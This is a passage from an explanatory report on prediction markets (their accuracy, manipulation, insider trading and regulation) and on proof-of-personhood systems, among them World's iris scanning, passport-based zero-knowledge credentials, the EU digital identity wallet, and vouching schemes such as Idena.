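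This estimate gives more weight to people with more money. Long waits before settlement also distort it. A contract that settles in two years may stay at 4 cents even if every trader thinks the chance is 1 percent, because betting against it would tie up 96 cents for two years to earn about 3 cents on average.

Buterin counts prediction markets as a defence because readers can rarely tell from a frightening headline how likely the outcome is. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets beat social media for truth seeking* quotes him as saying that he has sometimes read such a headline, checked Polymarket, the largest blockchain-based prediction market, and felt calmer. Traders who bet on a false rumour of war lose money, unlike people who spread it on social media. Buterin has a stake in the idea. He won $58,000 betting on the 2020 US election, as he mentions in *From prediction markets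 to info finance*, and he invested in Polymarket in 2024.

### From elections to football

Traders on Polymarket exchanged only tens of millions of dollars in all of 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, together handled about $24 billion of trading in April 2026, compared with under $5 billion the previous September. Volume across prediction markets reached $123.6 billion in October 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That figure comes from a16z crypto, an arm of Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has invested in Kalshi.

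These totals greatly overstate the money at risk because they count each contract at the $1 it might pay rather than the price the buyer paid. On one Saturday in September 2026, Kalshi's volume reached a record $3.01 billion. Tupikova's *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (2026) reports that 38 percent of it came from long-shot parlays, which pay only if several results all go the buyer's way. Buyers had staked $4.1 million on these parlays, so each dollar they risked added about $280 to the total.

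Most of the growth since 2024 has come from sport. Just before Buterin wrote that prediction markets had had a breakout year, politics made up most of the trading, with 90 percent of Kalshi's volume and 65 percent of Polymarket's in October and November 2024. Kalshi introduced sports contracts later, and they made up 80 percent of all its trading from July 2024 to spring 2026. On Polymarket, US election markets fell from 77 percent of volume in the last month before the 2024 vote to 3.4 percent before the 2026 midterms, according to TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026). *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on the midterms at $2.7 billion, less than Kalshi handled on its record Saturday.

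Sports betting is also the main reason for the legal fight in the United States. Kalshi operates under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, and argues that its sports contracts are financial swaps not subject to state gambling law. One federal appeals court accepted this argument in April 2026 and another rejected it in August (ABC News, 2026, *Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*). In October Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. By early November three appeals courts had split two to one, and three petitions were before the Supreme Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). Thirty-nine states have urged the Supreme Court to hear the issue.

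Polymarket returned to the United States in December 2025, after regulators had kept it out for nearly three years. The CFTC regulates its new American exchange, but did not regulate its larger international exchange when Pew examined the market in May 2026. Americans could reach the international exchange by disguising their location. Regulators in Singapore and Romania have blocked Polymarket as unlicensed gambling. The CFTC approved a rule on 4 December 2026 for judging contracts about war, terrorism, gaming and unlawful acts, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). The rule could affect the markets' value as a defence more than the dispute over football does, because contracts about war are among those a frightened reader would most want to consult.

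News organisations have quickly adopted prediction market prices. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) note in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* that Polymarket has an exclusive arrangement with Dow Jones covering *The Wall Street Journal*, *Barron's* and MarketWatch, and that CNN, CNBC and Fox have similar deals with Polymarket's rivals. The odds therefore reach many people who have never visited an exchange.

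### How accurate the prices are

A market is well calibrated if contracts priced at 70 cents pay out about 70 percent of the time. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) tested this with 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that calibration depends on the subject. Prices in political markets sit too close to 50 cents, so political events priced at 70 cents have happened more than 70 percent of the time. Prices in weather markets are too extreme shortly before settlement. Readers who know about these biases can correct for them, but a news graphic that shows only "70%" leaves them out.

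*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that every market-based forecaster it examined was more accurate than every poll-based one in the national contest of the 2024 US presidential race. The prediction market Kalshi also beat all the poll-based models in the state and Senate races. But someone who bet against Kalshi's prices on which party would control the House of Representatives, trusting the polling site FiveThirtyEight instead, could have made 32 cents per dollar. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days with little trading, which made them less accurate.

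A single presidential election provides little evidence about whether prediction markets forecast better than polling models, even when many markets cover it. Researchers often compare forecasts using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Contracts on Donald Trump's victory traded near 62 cents on election night, implying a probability of about 62 percent, while the main polling models had the race about even. Because Trump won, the market scored about 0.14 and the models about 0.25. Had he lost, the market would have scored about 0.38 and the models still about 0.25. The state races add less evidence than the same number of independent races would, since a polling error in one state usually appears in its neighbours too.

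Skilled people can match prediction markets without betting. In a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community funded in the 2010s, teams stated probabilities directly, and their statistically combined answers outperformed a prediction market on the same questions. Ibrahim and Zaki conclude from such comparisons that markets do have an advantage, but that it depends on who takes part and what they know.

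AI forecasters were close behind the best people by October 2025. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experienced "superforecasters" had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model had 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026. GPT-4.5, the best model in that comparison, was several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so AI has probably matched superforecasters or come close. Matching them would not show that AI beats a heavily traded market, which is a different benchmark.

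Cheap AI forecasts should matter most where few people trade. A market on a local water shortage may attract no traders, but an AI could produce an estimate for a few cents, either by trading in the market, as Buterin proposed, or by giving the estimate directly to the reader. Direct estimates would make the market unnecessary for many questions. A market still has an advantage when someone holds private information, because it pays that person to reveal it.

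### Whether manipulation corrects itself

Suppose the true chance of an event is 40 percent and a manipulator buys until the price reaches 60 cents. Informed traders can then pay 40 cents for the opposite contract, which is worth 60 cents on average, so they can expect a 50 percent return for pushing the price back. Economists who defend prediction markets argue that manipulation attempts can even improve accuracy, because the extra profit attracts people who know the subject.

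There is some evidence that prediction markets resist manipulation. In laboratory experiments in 2006, researchers paid some traders to distort prices, but the prices did not become less accurate. Economists who studied a century of betting on US presidential elections found that deliberate distortions usually faded quickly.

In a less reassuring later field experiment, researchers made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, and could still detect the effect on prices after 60 days. The effect shrank over time, and markets with more traders were harder to move. Play money gives people less reason to correct an error than real money does, but real money has not always been enough either. In 2012 a single trader on Intrade, an earlier exchange, lost about $4 million backing Mitt Romney for president. That trader supplied around a third of the money bet on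 Romney in the last two weeks, and Romney's odds stayed higher on Intrade than on a rival exchange.

A manipulator's order looks the same to other traders as a well-informed one. In 2024 a French trader bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and many observers suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the favourite. The trader had commissioned private polls and made about $85 million, so anyone who had assumed manipulation and taken the other side would have lost money.

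Correction may also come too late for readers, because a price quoted in an article stays there even if traders reverse it an hour later. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 173.7 million Polymarket trades with news coverage from 2024 and 2025. They found 44,976 jumps of at least five percentage points backed by heavy trading in one direction. In the days after a jump, journalists quoted that market's odds about a third more often than usual. This does not prove that the jumps caused the coverage, since the same news may have caused both.

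They also estimated how much trading accompanies a five-point move that journalists then quote. For example, if a five-point move takes $100,000 of trading and journalists quote one in ten such moves, the figure is $1 million. The actual estimates were about $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because the markets that are cheap to move seldom make the news. A manipulator could lose much less than this, since the contracts they bought could be resold or might even pay out. A national campaign or a government could afford to lose even the full amount.

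### Insiders, disputed results and fake trades

In January 2026 a new Polymarket account made more than $400,000 from about $32,000 in bets that Nicolás Maduro would soon no longer be Venezuela's president. It placed the last of them hours before American forces captured him. The public learned little from these bets, because the account paid roughly 7 cents per contract on average, a price that still implied a small chance of Maduro's removal while somebody apparently knew that it was coming. Some economists welcome insider trading in these markets because it adds private information to the price, but insiders profit most when they buy without moving the price, which leaves the public uninformed. From 29 January 2027 US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*), which should make insiders easier to find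 afterwards.

A market can also settle on a false outcome. In March 2025, Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. Ukraine did not agree to one in that time, but the contract settled as though it had. Polymarket leaves disputed results to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and one holder had cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket conceded that the result was not what its users expected, but gave no refunds.

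Bets can give people a reason to falsify the sources used to settle them. In November 2025 someone made an unauthorised edit to the Institute for the Study of War's online map of Ukraine. The map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad just as a Polymarket contract on the town was due to settle. The timing suggests the edit was made to win a bet.

In wash trading, one person trades between accounts they control, usually to make a market look busy or to collect rewards for activity. Columbia University researchers estimated in 2025 that wash trading made up about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over the previous three years, and nearly 60 percent at its peak in December 2024. Wash trades don't necessarily distort the price, but they make a market with little real trading look more liquid than it is, so readers may trust its price more than they should.

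### Better informed, or harder to deceive?

Few people use these markets directly. In an Ipsos poll from early 2026, reported in FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*, 42 percent of Americans had never heard of them, and only 3 percent had used Kalshi in the previous six months. Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports a survey in which 57 percent were unfamiliar with the markets, but 19 percent had ever bet on one. That figure is higher than Kalshi's 3 percent partly because it covers a longer period, and some respondents may have counted ordinary sports betting.

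People who see the odds in the news probably get a better estimate of who will win a major election than they would from a single poll or a confident pundit. The accuracy studies support this, but they measure the accuracy of prices, not of what readers believe after seeing them. An experiment could test the effect on readers by showing some people a news story with the odds and others the same story without them, then comparing the accuracy of their expectations. The growth in trading doesn't show whether readers are better informed, especially since most of the trading is on football.

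The case that markets make people harder to deceive is weaker. A price can calm someone who has read an exaggerated headline about an invasion, because the contract will settle on whether the invasion happens. But many false claims have no such contract. During the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, a market could have shown that the conservative candidate was unlikely to win, but not that the viral claim about the 24,000 votes was false. Some readers would have taken the low price as further evidence of fraud.

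Prediction markets also offer a new way to deceive the public. Now that newsrooms quote market odds, a campaign that wants to look like the winner can trade in a prominent market to raise its odds and let partner news organisations report them, instead of having to mislead pollsters or journalists. Newsrooms could make this harder by quoting an average over several days and more than one exchange, and by reporting how much money it would take to move the price.

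## World and iris-based proof of personhood

Wash trading on Polymarket and coordinated rating on Community Notes are easier when one person can open many accounts. Phone checks do little to prevent this because attackers can bypass them cheaply. World, the largest private proof-of-personhood project, checks irises instead, because a person cannot acquire additional ones.

World launched in July 2023 as Worldcoin, offering a new cryptocurrency, WLD, to people who agreed to an eye scan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded its developer, Tools for Humanity, in 2019. Fortune (2023) described the project's premise as a world so full of bots and AI that it becomes hard to tell who is real. Torpey (2026) points out in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next* that Altman is also helping to create this problem, because OpenAI's video app Sora 2 makes fake video easier to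 produce.

### From an eye to an anonymous proof

To enrol, a person looks into the Orb, a device about the size of a football. It photographs the face and both irises and checks that they belong to a living person. Software then measures the texture of each iris at many points and turns the results into an iris code, a string of 12,800 zeros and ones. A second string, called a mask, marks the bits to ignore because an eyelash or eyelid covered that part of the iris.

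The system compares the new code with every earlier one, using the share of bits that differ:

distance = differing bits / bits visible in both codes

Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Two images of the same eye differ in far fewer, so a distance below a fixed threshold counts as a match. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) explains that the system tries each code at 31 slight rotations, in case the person's head was tilted, and does this for both eyes. With 17.9 million people enrolled, each newcomer requires about 1.1 billion comparisons. Bloemen and colleagues reached 4.29 billion comparisons a second with 24 high-end graphics chips. At that rate, the search would take about a quarter of a second, or 14 seconds with a billion people enrolled.

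A leak from a central database of iris codes would be dangerous because people can't change their eyes as they change a password. World therefore uses secret sharing, which splits each code into pieces that are meaningless on their own. For example, three parties could share the secret digit 1 by holding the numbers 4, 9 and 8. These add up to 21, whose last digit is the secret, but each number alone looks random. The real protocol also lets the parties compute the distance between two codes without reassembling either. It assumes that all three parties follow the instructions and that no two collude, since two could reconstruct the codes by pooling their pieces.

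According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the parties include the blockchain company Nethermind and university groups in Germany, South Korea and California, and neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers. Biometric Update also reported that World moved its codes to secret sharing only in May 2024, when it deleted the earlier system and the codes in it. People who enrolled in the first ten months had to trust World with much more than later users did.

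If the search finds no match, the newcomer receives a World ID. The person's phone holds a secret key, and World adds a value derived from it to a list of enrolled people. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof that its key belongs to someone on the list, without revealing which entry. It also sends a marker, called a nullifier. The copy of World's white paper published by WorldDAO describes how the phone computes it:

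nullifier = hash(secret key, application, action)

A hash is a function that always gives the same output for the same input, but nobody can feasibly work out the input from the output. If someone votes twice in the same poll, both votes carry the same nullifier, and the website rejects the second. A vote in a different poll produces an unrelated nullifier, so the organisers of the two polls cannot tell that the same person took part in both.

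None of this helps if one person can enrol twice. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how this could happen even if every comparison is correct. Someone opens two enrolment sessions at once, and the system checks both before it records either, so neither check finds an earlier code. Wang and colleagues could not tell from World's published protocol whether it prevents this, and they did not audit the system in use. A cheat would probably need two Orbs close together and a delay between checking a code and recording it, so the gap looks hard to exploit on a large scale.

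A dishonest scanner manufacturer is a more serious risk. Buterin warned in his July 2023 essay on biometric proof of personhood that a manufacturer could build in a backdoor to create any number of fake identities. The cryptography would not expose them, because it proves only that an identity is on the list of registered identities.

### Why errors matter more as the database grows

The comparison can go wrong by matching a newcomer with a stranger, which shuts out an honest person, or by failing to recognise someone who has enrolled before, which gives a cheat a second World ID. Only the first error becomes more likely as the database grows, because each person already enrolled is another stranger whom the newcomer might match. If p is the chance that two strangers match and N people have enrolled, the newcomer's chance of rejection is:

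1 − (1 − p)^N

WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, from the same white paper, reports that a well-known iris system matches two strangers' eyes 1.1 times in ten million. If a match on either eye triggers rejection, p is about 2.2 in ten million. The system would then wrongly reject about 20 percent of newcomers with a million people enrolled, and 98 percent with 17.9 million. If rejection requires a match on both eyes, and errors in the two eyes are independent, p falls to about 1.2 in 100 trillion. With a billion people enrolled, the system would then wrongly reject about one newcomer in 83,000.

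The white paper therefore concludes that a system for billions of people must require both eyes to match. But this makes cheating easier, since someone enrolling again succeeds if the system fails to recognise even one eye. The same iris system fails to recognise an eye 0.014 percent of the time, so about 0.03 percent of cheats would get through. A leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC produces fewer false matches but misses 4.5 percent of eyes, which would let through almost 9 percent of cheats. The white paper puts World's performance close to the better of these figures, but that is its developer's assessment.

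Someone who wants a second account may also be able to make the scanner less likely to recognise them. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* mentions studies suggesting that alcohol, which dilates the pupils, can stop iris scanners from recognising people. Forrester was concerned that this would inconvenience honest users, but the same failure at enrolment would help someone register twice.

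The iris is still a much better choice than the face. John Daugman, who invented the iris code, calculated how many people a system can enrol before it will probably confuse at least one pair. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of chances for an error grows roughly with the square of the population. His paper *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity* shows that a face recognition system that confuses one pair in a thousand reaches this point with 38 people, while a system using both irises and a strict matching threshold could work for 12 billion. Tests by a US government institute, with 1.2 trillion comparisons, closely matched his predictions for single eyes, but nobody can directly test the error rate of one in 10^20 that the two-eye figure requires.

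World ID no longer always requires an iris scan. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* describes three levels of proof (a selfie, a government document or an Orb scan) and reports that each company chooses which to accept. A selfie may keep out simple bots, but by Daugman's arithmetic a face is not nearly distinctive enough to show that someone has only one account among millions.

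### How many people have enrolled

World's headline totals often mix people who have had their eyes scanned with people who have only installed the app. In April 2025 it counted 26.1 million World IDs, but Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that 12.35 million of them belonged to verified people. By February 2026 the app had nearly 40 million users and World had verified over 17 million people, according to Biometric Update.

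All the counts of verified people originate with World. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* relayed the January 2025 figure. The September 2025 figure comes from Eightco (2025), which holds WLD and benefits if the project looks popular.

| Date | Verified people | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 2 million, from trials before the launch | World |
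| Mid-2024 | about 6.5 million | World |
| January 2025 | 10 million | Biometric Update |
| April 2025 | 12.35 million | Protos |
| September 2025 | 16.9 million | Eightco |
| April 2026 | 17.9 million | Axios |

The April 2026 total, the latest available, is less than 2 percent of World's goal of a billion people and about one in 460 people worldwide. Only about 1.1 million of the people counted live in North America, where most of the companies that might use World ID are based.

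Growth had also slowed sharply. World added 6.9 million people in the first nine months of 2025, but only about a million in the six and a half months after that. At the slower rate, it would need more than 500 years to reach a billion. Regulators in Colombia, the Philippines and Thailand acted against World in October and November 2025, which probably explains part of the slowdown. The falling price of WLD may explain more, since it made the reward for a scan less attractive. By October 2026, the coin had lost about 95 percent of its peak value.

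World has had plenty of money to spend on growth. It had raised well over $200 million from venture capital firms by its launch, and sold $135 million of WLD in May 2025. PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026) reported that it raised another $52.5 million in July 2026. But in June 2026 Tools for Humanity laid off staff, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). Business Insider reported that its heads of security and privacy had already left.

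### Where people can use a World ID

World's early lists of integrations overstated how many services asked for a World ID. In 2023 it named Discord, Microsoft, Reddit and Shopify among the companies whose products worked with World ID, but according to a notice carried by FF News, this did not imply any partnership or endorsement.

The later integrations of World ID are more substantial. Tinder began piloting it in Japan in April 2025. A year later, World announced that the Tinder integration would expand to the United States, where verified users can display a badge on their profiles. In April 2026, Docusign was testing World ID as evidence that a real person had signed a document. Zoom announced its integration the same month and made it available to business customers on 18 October.

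Torpey describes how the Zoom check compares three images: the one the Orb took at enrolment, a new selfie from the user's phone, and frames from the video call. If all three show the same face, a badge appears beside the participant. The badge would have helped against the deepfakes on Arup's video call, if the employee had known to distrust colleagues without one. But it stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours after a check, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. It therefore shows only that the account's owner passed a recent check, and the face now on the screen could still be fake.

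World also launched a set of identity tools for banks and other financial firms in October 2026. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reported that large financial companies, including Bain Capital and VanEck Funds, were adopting World's technology and would keep Orbs in their offices to enrol employees. Neither company is a bank, and according to The Block, a cryptocurrency news site cited by Torpey, World named no bank as a customer and described its partners as exploring the technology. Two of the five initial partners for the Zoom product, Pantera Capital and Bain Capital, had bought WLD, in Bain's case through its cryptocurrency arm. Their interest is therefore weaker evidence of demand than interest from companies with no stake in the coin.

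The announcements don't include figures for how many Tinder profiles have the badge or how many Zoom calls use the check. All these uses are optional. A large social network that required an Orb scan would shut out more than 99 percent of the world's population, so World ID cannot yet make fake crowds impossible, which is what Buterin most wanted from proof of personhood.

### What regulators objected to

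Many countries allow companies to process biometric data only with a person's free consent. Several regulators decided that people who were paid to have their eyes scanned had not consented freely.

Kenya suspended World's scanning in August 2023, about a week after the launch. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because World had used WLD to induce people to consent. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority banned payment for scans, but not the scans themselves. World appealed and lost. It suspended enrolment in Brazil rather than continue without paying, which suggests it expected few people to come for the World ID alone.

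In October 2025, Colombia's regulator ordered World to close permanently for breaking data protection law. The Philippines ordered it to stop the same month, saying its tokens were an "undue influence" on consent. Thai police and financial regulators also raided a scanning site that month over suspected unlicensed cryptocurrency trading. In November, Thailand's data protection committee ordered World to stop scanning and delete the iris data of about 1.2 million people. World denies buying biometric data and describes the tokens as a share in the network.

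The first complaints in Europe were about children and control over personal data. Spain imposed a three-month ban in March 2024 after people reported that World had scanned minors, given users too little information and not let them withdraw consent. Portugal imposed a 90-day ban on similar grounds later that month. World accused the Spanish regulator of bypassing the European Union's procedure, which it said gave the lead to the authority in Bavaria, where Tools for Humanity has its European base. A Spanish court refused to lift the ban, and World later agreed to stay out of Spain while the Bavarian inquiry continued. It also introduced age checks and let users delete their iris codes.

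In December 2024, the Bavarian authority ordered World to provide a deletion procedure that complied with European law, to obtain explicit consent for some of its processing, and to erase some data it had collected without a sufficient legal basis. World appealed, arguing that its split codes are anonymous and so no longer personal data.

The right to deletion conflicts with the purpose of the database. If World deletes someone's iris code, it can no longer recognise that person, who could then enrol again and hold two World IDs unless World has cancelled the first. World waits six months before deleting a code, which delays re-enrolment but doesn't prevent it. Mass deletions, such as those Kenya and Thailand ordered, could let many more people enrol again.

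In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning after finding that collecting images of faces and irises was "unnecessary and excessive". That objection would apply even if World paid nobody and deleted data on request. The commissioner also objected that World could keep images for up to ten years to train its AI models.

World generally replies that its design protects privacy. Tools for Humanity says that the Orb deletes all data after verification and that an encrypted copy stays on the user's phone. Tiago Sada, its chief product officer, told Fortune that users don't have to give their photos to anyone at World and that outsiders can inspect the code. This reasonably answers fears of a central database of faces, at least since the 2024 changes, but it does not address whether a poor person offered money for a scan can freely consent.

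### Rented accounts and AI agents

World can check that each account began with a different person, but not that the same person still controls it. In May 2023, before the official launch, the Chinese cryptocurrency outlet BlockBeats reported that traders were selling verified accounts for $30 or less. World acknowledged hundreds of cases in which people had enrolled and passed their World ID to someone else's app. At $30 each, 10,000 accounts would cost $300,000, more than a hundred times as much as the same number of phone-verified accounts in the United States. That cost would deter most spammers, but not a government or a well-funded campaign.

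Paying people to enrol probably makes this trade easier, since someone who came for the tokens may have no other use for a World ID. The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the US National Defense University also warns that hostile states could acquire World IDs covertly, and that a regime in control of the Orbs could coerce people.

World's main protection against people selling their World IDs is Face Auth, which it first piloted in September 2024. The phone compares a new selfie with the image from the Orb, so a buyer with a different face fails the check whenever a service requests it. In his 2023 essay, Buterin also suggested letting people enrol again and cancel their old ID, so that buyers have little reason to pay much for an ID the seller could cancel the next day.

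Neither works well against account rental. The owner can take a selfie whenever the customer needs one, and a customer who wants a single vote does not care what happens to the account afterwards. World's privacy protections also make rental hard to detect. If one buyer rents 10,000 accounts, the website receives 10,000 valid proofs with nothing to connect them.

In March 2026, World announced AgentKit, which lets verified people delegate their World IDs to AI agents, according to signumgc's *Prevent Double Human*. A shop can then limit each person to two concert tickets, even if software does the buying. For actions with larger consequences, Dock Labs, a digital identity company, summarises an argument that agents need "accountable delegation" more than proof of a human, because the other party needs to know what the person authorised and who is liable if the agent goes beyond it. World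 is working on part of this with the software companies Okta and Vercel, whose planned tools would verify that a person had approved a particular action.

A delegated World ID shows that a person is behind an account, but not that a person is acting. Even without AgentKit, someone can verify an account and then paste in text from a chatbot. University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum. If the forum had required World IDs, the researchers would have needed a different verified person for each account. That would have limited how many invented people they could present, but each account could still have posted many AI-written arguments.

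## Proving personhood by passport, government wallet or vouching

World scans irises because it has no other way of telling whether a newcomer has enrolled before. Other projects base proof of personhood on official documents, which draw on records governments already keep, or on confirmation from people who know the applicant.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for any personhood credential system. Under the first, a credential limit, an issuer gives each person at most one credential and takes precautions, such as a short expiry date, against people passing theirs on. Under the second, unlinkable pseudonymity, the holder has a different pseudonym at each website, and nobody can connect the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

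Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, because a single issuer would have too much power over people's access to the internet. One person could then hold several credentials. A forum that accepted five issuers would have to allow up to five accounts per person, but it would still stop someone from opening 10,000.

### Passports

The apps Self and ZKPassport work much like Buterin's 2023 passport example. They use a phone to read the government's signature from the passport's chip and turn it into a zero-knowledge proof.

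Google Cloud's *Scaling zero-knowledge identity* (2026), a white paper about its customer Self, describes the steps. The phone encrypts the passport data and sends it, with a secret number, to a sealed-off computer in Google's cloud. This computer checks the signature and calculates two values:

marker = hash(passport data)

commitment = hash(secret, passport data)

A public registry rejects any marker it has seen before, so nobody can register the same passport twice. Otherwise it stores the commitment. When a website later asks for proof, the cloud computer shows that the user's commitment is somewhere in the registry and calculates a third value:

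site marker = hash(secret, website)

The website receives the site marker and whatever fact it asked for, such as that the user is over 18. The site marker exposes second accounts the same way World's nullifiers do.

This privacy is good but incomplete. A passport office has its citizens' passport data, so with these formulas it could calculate their markers and find out who has registered. It could not find out which websites they use, because it doesn't have their secrets. Renewal could also weaken the limit of one registration per person, because someone with a new passport can register again if the marker depends on the passport's number or expiry date.

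Users of Self also have to trust the cloud computer. The white paper lists keeping passport data on the phone among Self's requirements, but the design sends the data to the cloud in encrypted form and deletes it afterwards. Governments sign passports in many ways, and checking them all can take hundreds of gigabytes of memory, far more than a phone has. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aztec Labs acquires ZKPassport maker Obsidion as age verification pressure mounts* (2026), ZKPassport nonetheless keeps everything on the phone and covers documents from more than 130 countries.

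Websites have to trust the governments that issue passports. A state could create fake users by signing passports for people who do not exist, and the proofs would be valid. A website could ask for each user's nationality and exclude that state, but this would also exclude its real citizens. Dual nationals can register once with each passport. In an essay that MEXC republished in translation, Buterin treats multiple citizenship as a marginal difference between passport and iris systems. That is reasonable for spam, because a second account is of little use to a spammer, but in an online vote dual nationals could vote twice.

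A borrowed or stolen passport also works unless the app compares the user's face with the photograph on the chip. Forgery is a newer worry, because the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might also affect passport signatures. If they do, the problem will last for years because many passports are valid for ten years.

The largest group left out is people with no official identity document, whom Adler and colleagues put at around 850 million. Many more have an identity card but no passport, so Self also accepts identity cards from 35 countries and Aadhaar, India's national identity system, which covers more than 1.4 billion people, according to AlexaBlockchain.

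### Age checks and mobile driving licences

Much of the demand for these tools, SiliconANGLE reports, comes from laws in Britain, Australia and parts of the United States that require websites to check ages. But proof of age alone doesn't stop a 40-year-old from opening a hundred accounts and truthfully proving for each that the owner is an adult. To limit each person to one account, the website must also ask for something like Self's site marker, which a child-safety law gives it no reason to do.

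Mobile driving licences, which are signed digital licences stored on a phone, have the same limitation. They still improve on the usual American check, a photograph of a plastic card, because AI can fake the photograph but not the signature. Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on top of these licences. The EFF, a digital rights group, objects that frequent age checks could keep people who cannot get an ID off much of the internet, and that zero-knowledge proofs do nothing about the profiles data brokers already hold.

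### The European Union's wallet

The European Union requires every member state to offer its citizens and residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents such as identity cards and driving licences. Use is voluntary and generally free, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a guide from Estonia's information systems authority (RIA).

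The 27 EU states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a digital identity wallet. Romania launched its ROWallet around the beginning of September, according to Liang's *Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). By the middle of that month, only three states had delivered a wallet, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) quotes a Latvian official who expected practically no country to meet the deadline, partly because the European Commission had not finished the certification rules. Wallets already released may therefore still need certification.

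A 2026 progress review from the Council of the EU was much more favorable. It assessed 42 recommendations and rated only the wallet as "significant progress". The rating was for development work and pilots, which come well before majority coverage.

Cryptographers' main objection is that the wallet makes people traceable. A conventional digital signature is a fixed string of digits, so a phone that shows the same signed document to two websites gives both the same string. The websites can then compare records and recognise the visitor, even if neither asked for a name. A state can reduce this risk by issuing, say, 50 copies of the document, each with a different signature and used only once. But the state knows whose copies they are, so a website that shares its records with the state can still identify the visitor.

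According to slides published by the IACR, an international association of cryptographers, no system of conventional signatures can prevent this last kind of tracing, and the wallet's design therefore breaks EU law. The law forbids issuers to obtain data that would let them track people's transactions and requires support for techniques that ensure unlinkability. In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity’s ARF #200*, a 2024 statement, a group of cryptographers saw no way to repair the design and asked for a larger redesign.

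Their alternative is the anonymous credential, which cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s. With one common type, the phone proves that it holds a valid signature without showing it. The proof is new each time, so no two visits look alike. Speed is no longer an obstacle, since a version called BBS#, described by the IACR (2025), takes around 70 milliseconds on some Android phones. In December 2025 the EU's data protection supervisor still found that few systems had adopted anonymous credentials (EDPS, *TechDispatch #3/2025*). Moro, in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption*, blames this less on indifference about privacy than on technology and institutions that are hard to change.

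Digital rights groups told Euronews in September 2026 that the wallet's safeguards were not ready. Better privacy alone would not make the wallet a proof of personhood, because one citizen could send a website ten unlinkable proofs and appear to be ten people. To prevent this, the website could ask for names, which would end anonymity, or the wallet could supply a marker that repeats only when the same person returns to the same website. Even then, a citizen of one member state who lives in another might be able to get two wallets.

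### Vouching

White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry, says people in that industry wanted to confirm that an account belonged to a unique person without relying on a state or another central authority. She gives the projects BrightID and Proof of Humanity as examples.

BrightID asks users to connect with people they know and uses the resulting network to assess whether an account looks real. Adler and colleagues think vouching can be good evidence that a person exists but poor evidence that they have only one account. Someone could join once through coworkers and again through a sports club, even if everyone who vouched for them told the truth. Vouching also excludes people who know few existing members.

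Proof of Humanity adds a penalty for cheating. An applicant submits a video and a deposit, and at least one member has to vouch for them. For several days, any member can challenge the application and win the deposit if an online court agrees. Members have to see the video to challenge it, so the system falls well short of unlinkable pseudonymity. Convincing fake video has also made the check less reliable since the project began.

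### What happened at Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, had everyone prove they were human by taking a test at the same moment. Newcomers needed an invitation, but no documents or testimony from friends. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman recount its history in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024). Nikulin is a founder of Idena, which makes the paper's unflattering findings more credible.

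Every one to three weeks, Idena gave participants two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same photographs in two orders, only one of which made a sensible story. Since everyone took the test at the same time, hardly anyone could manage more than one account, and those who did managed two or three. Participants earned cryptocurrency, and Idena locked a fifth of it in the account. A seller could withdraw this money right after selling the account, which also cancelled the account, so people had good reason not to buy one.

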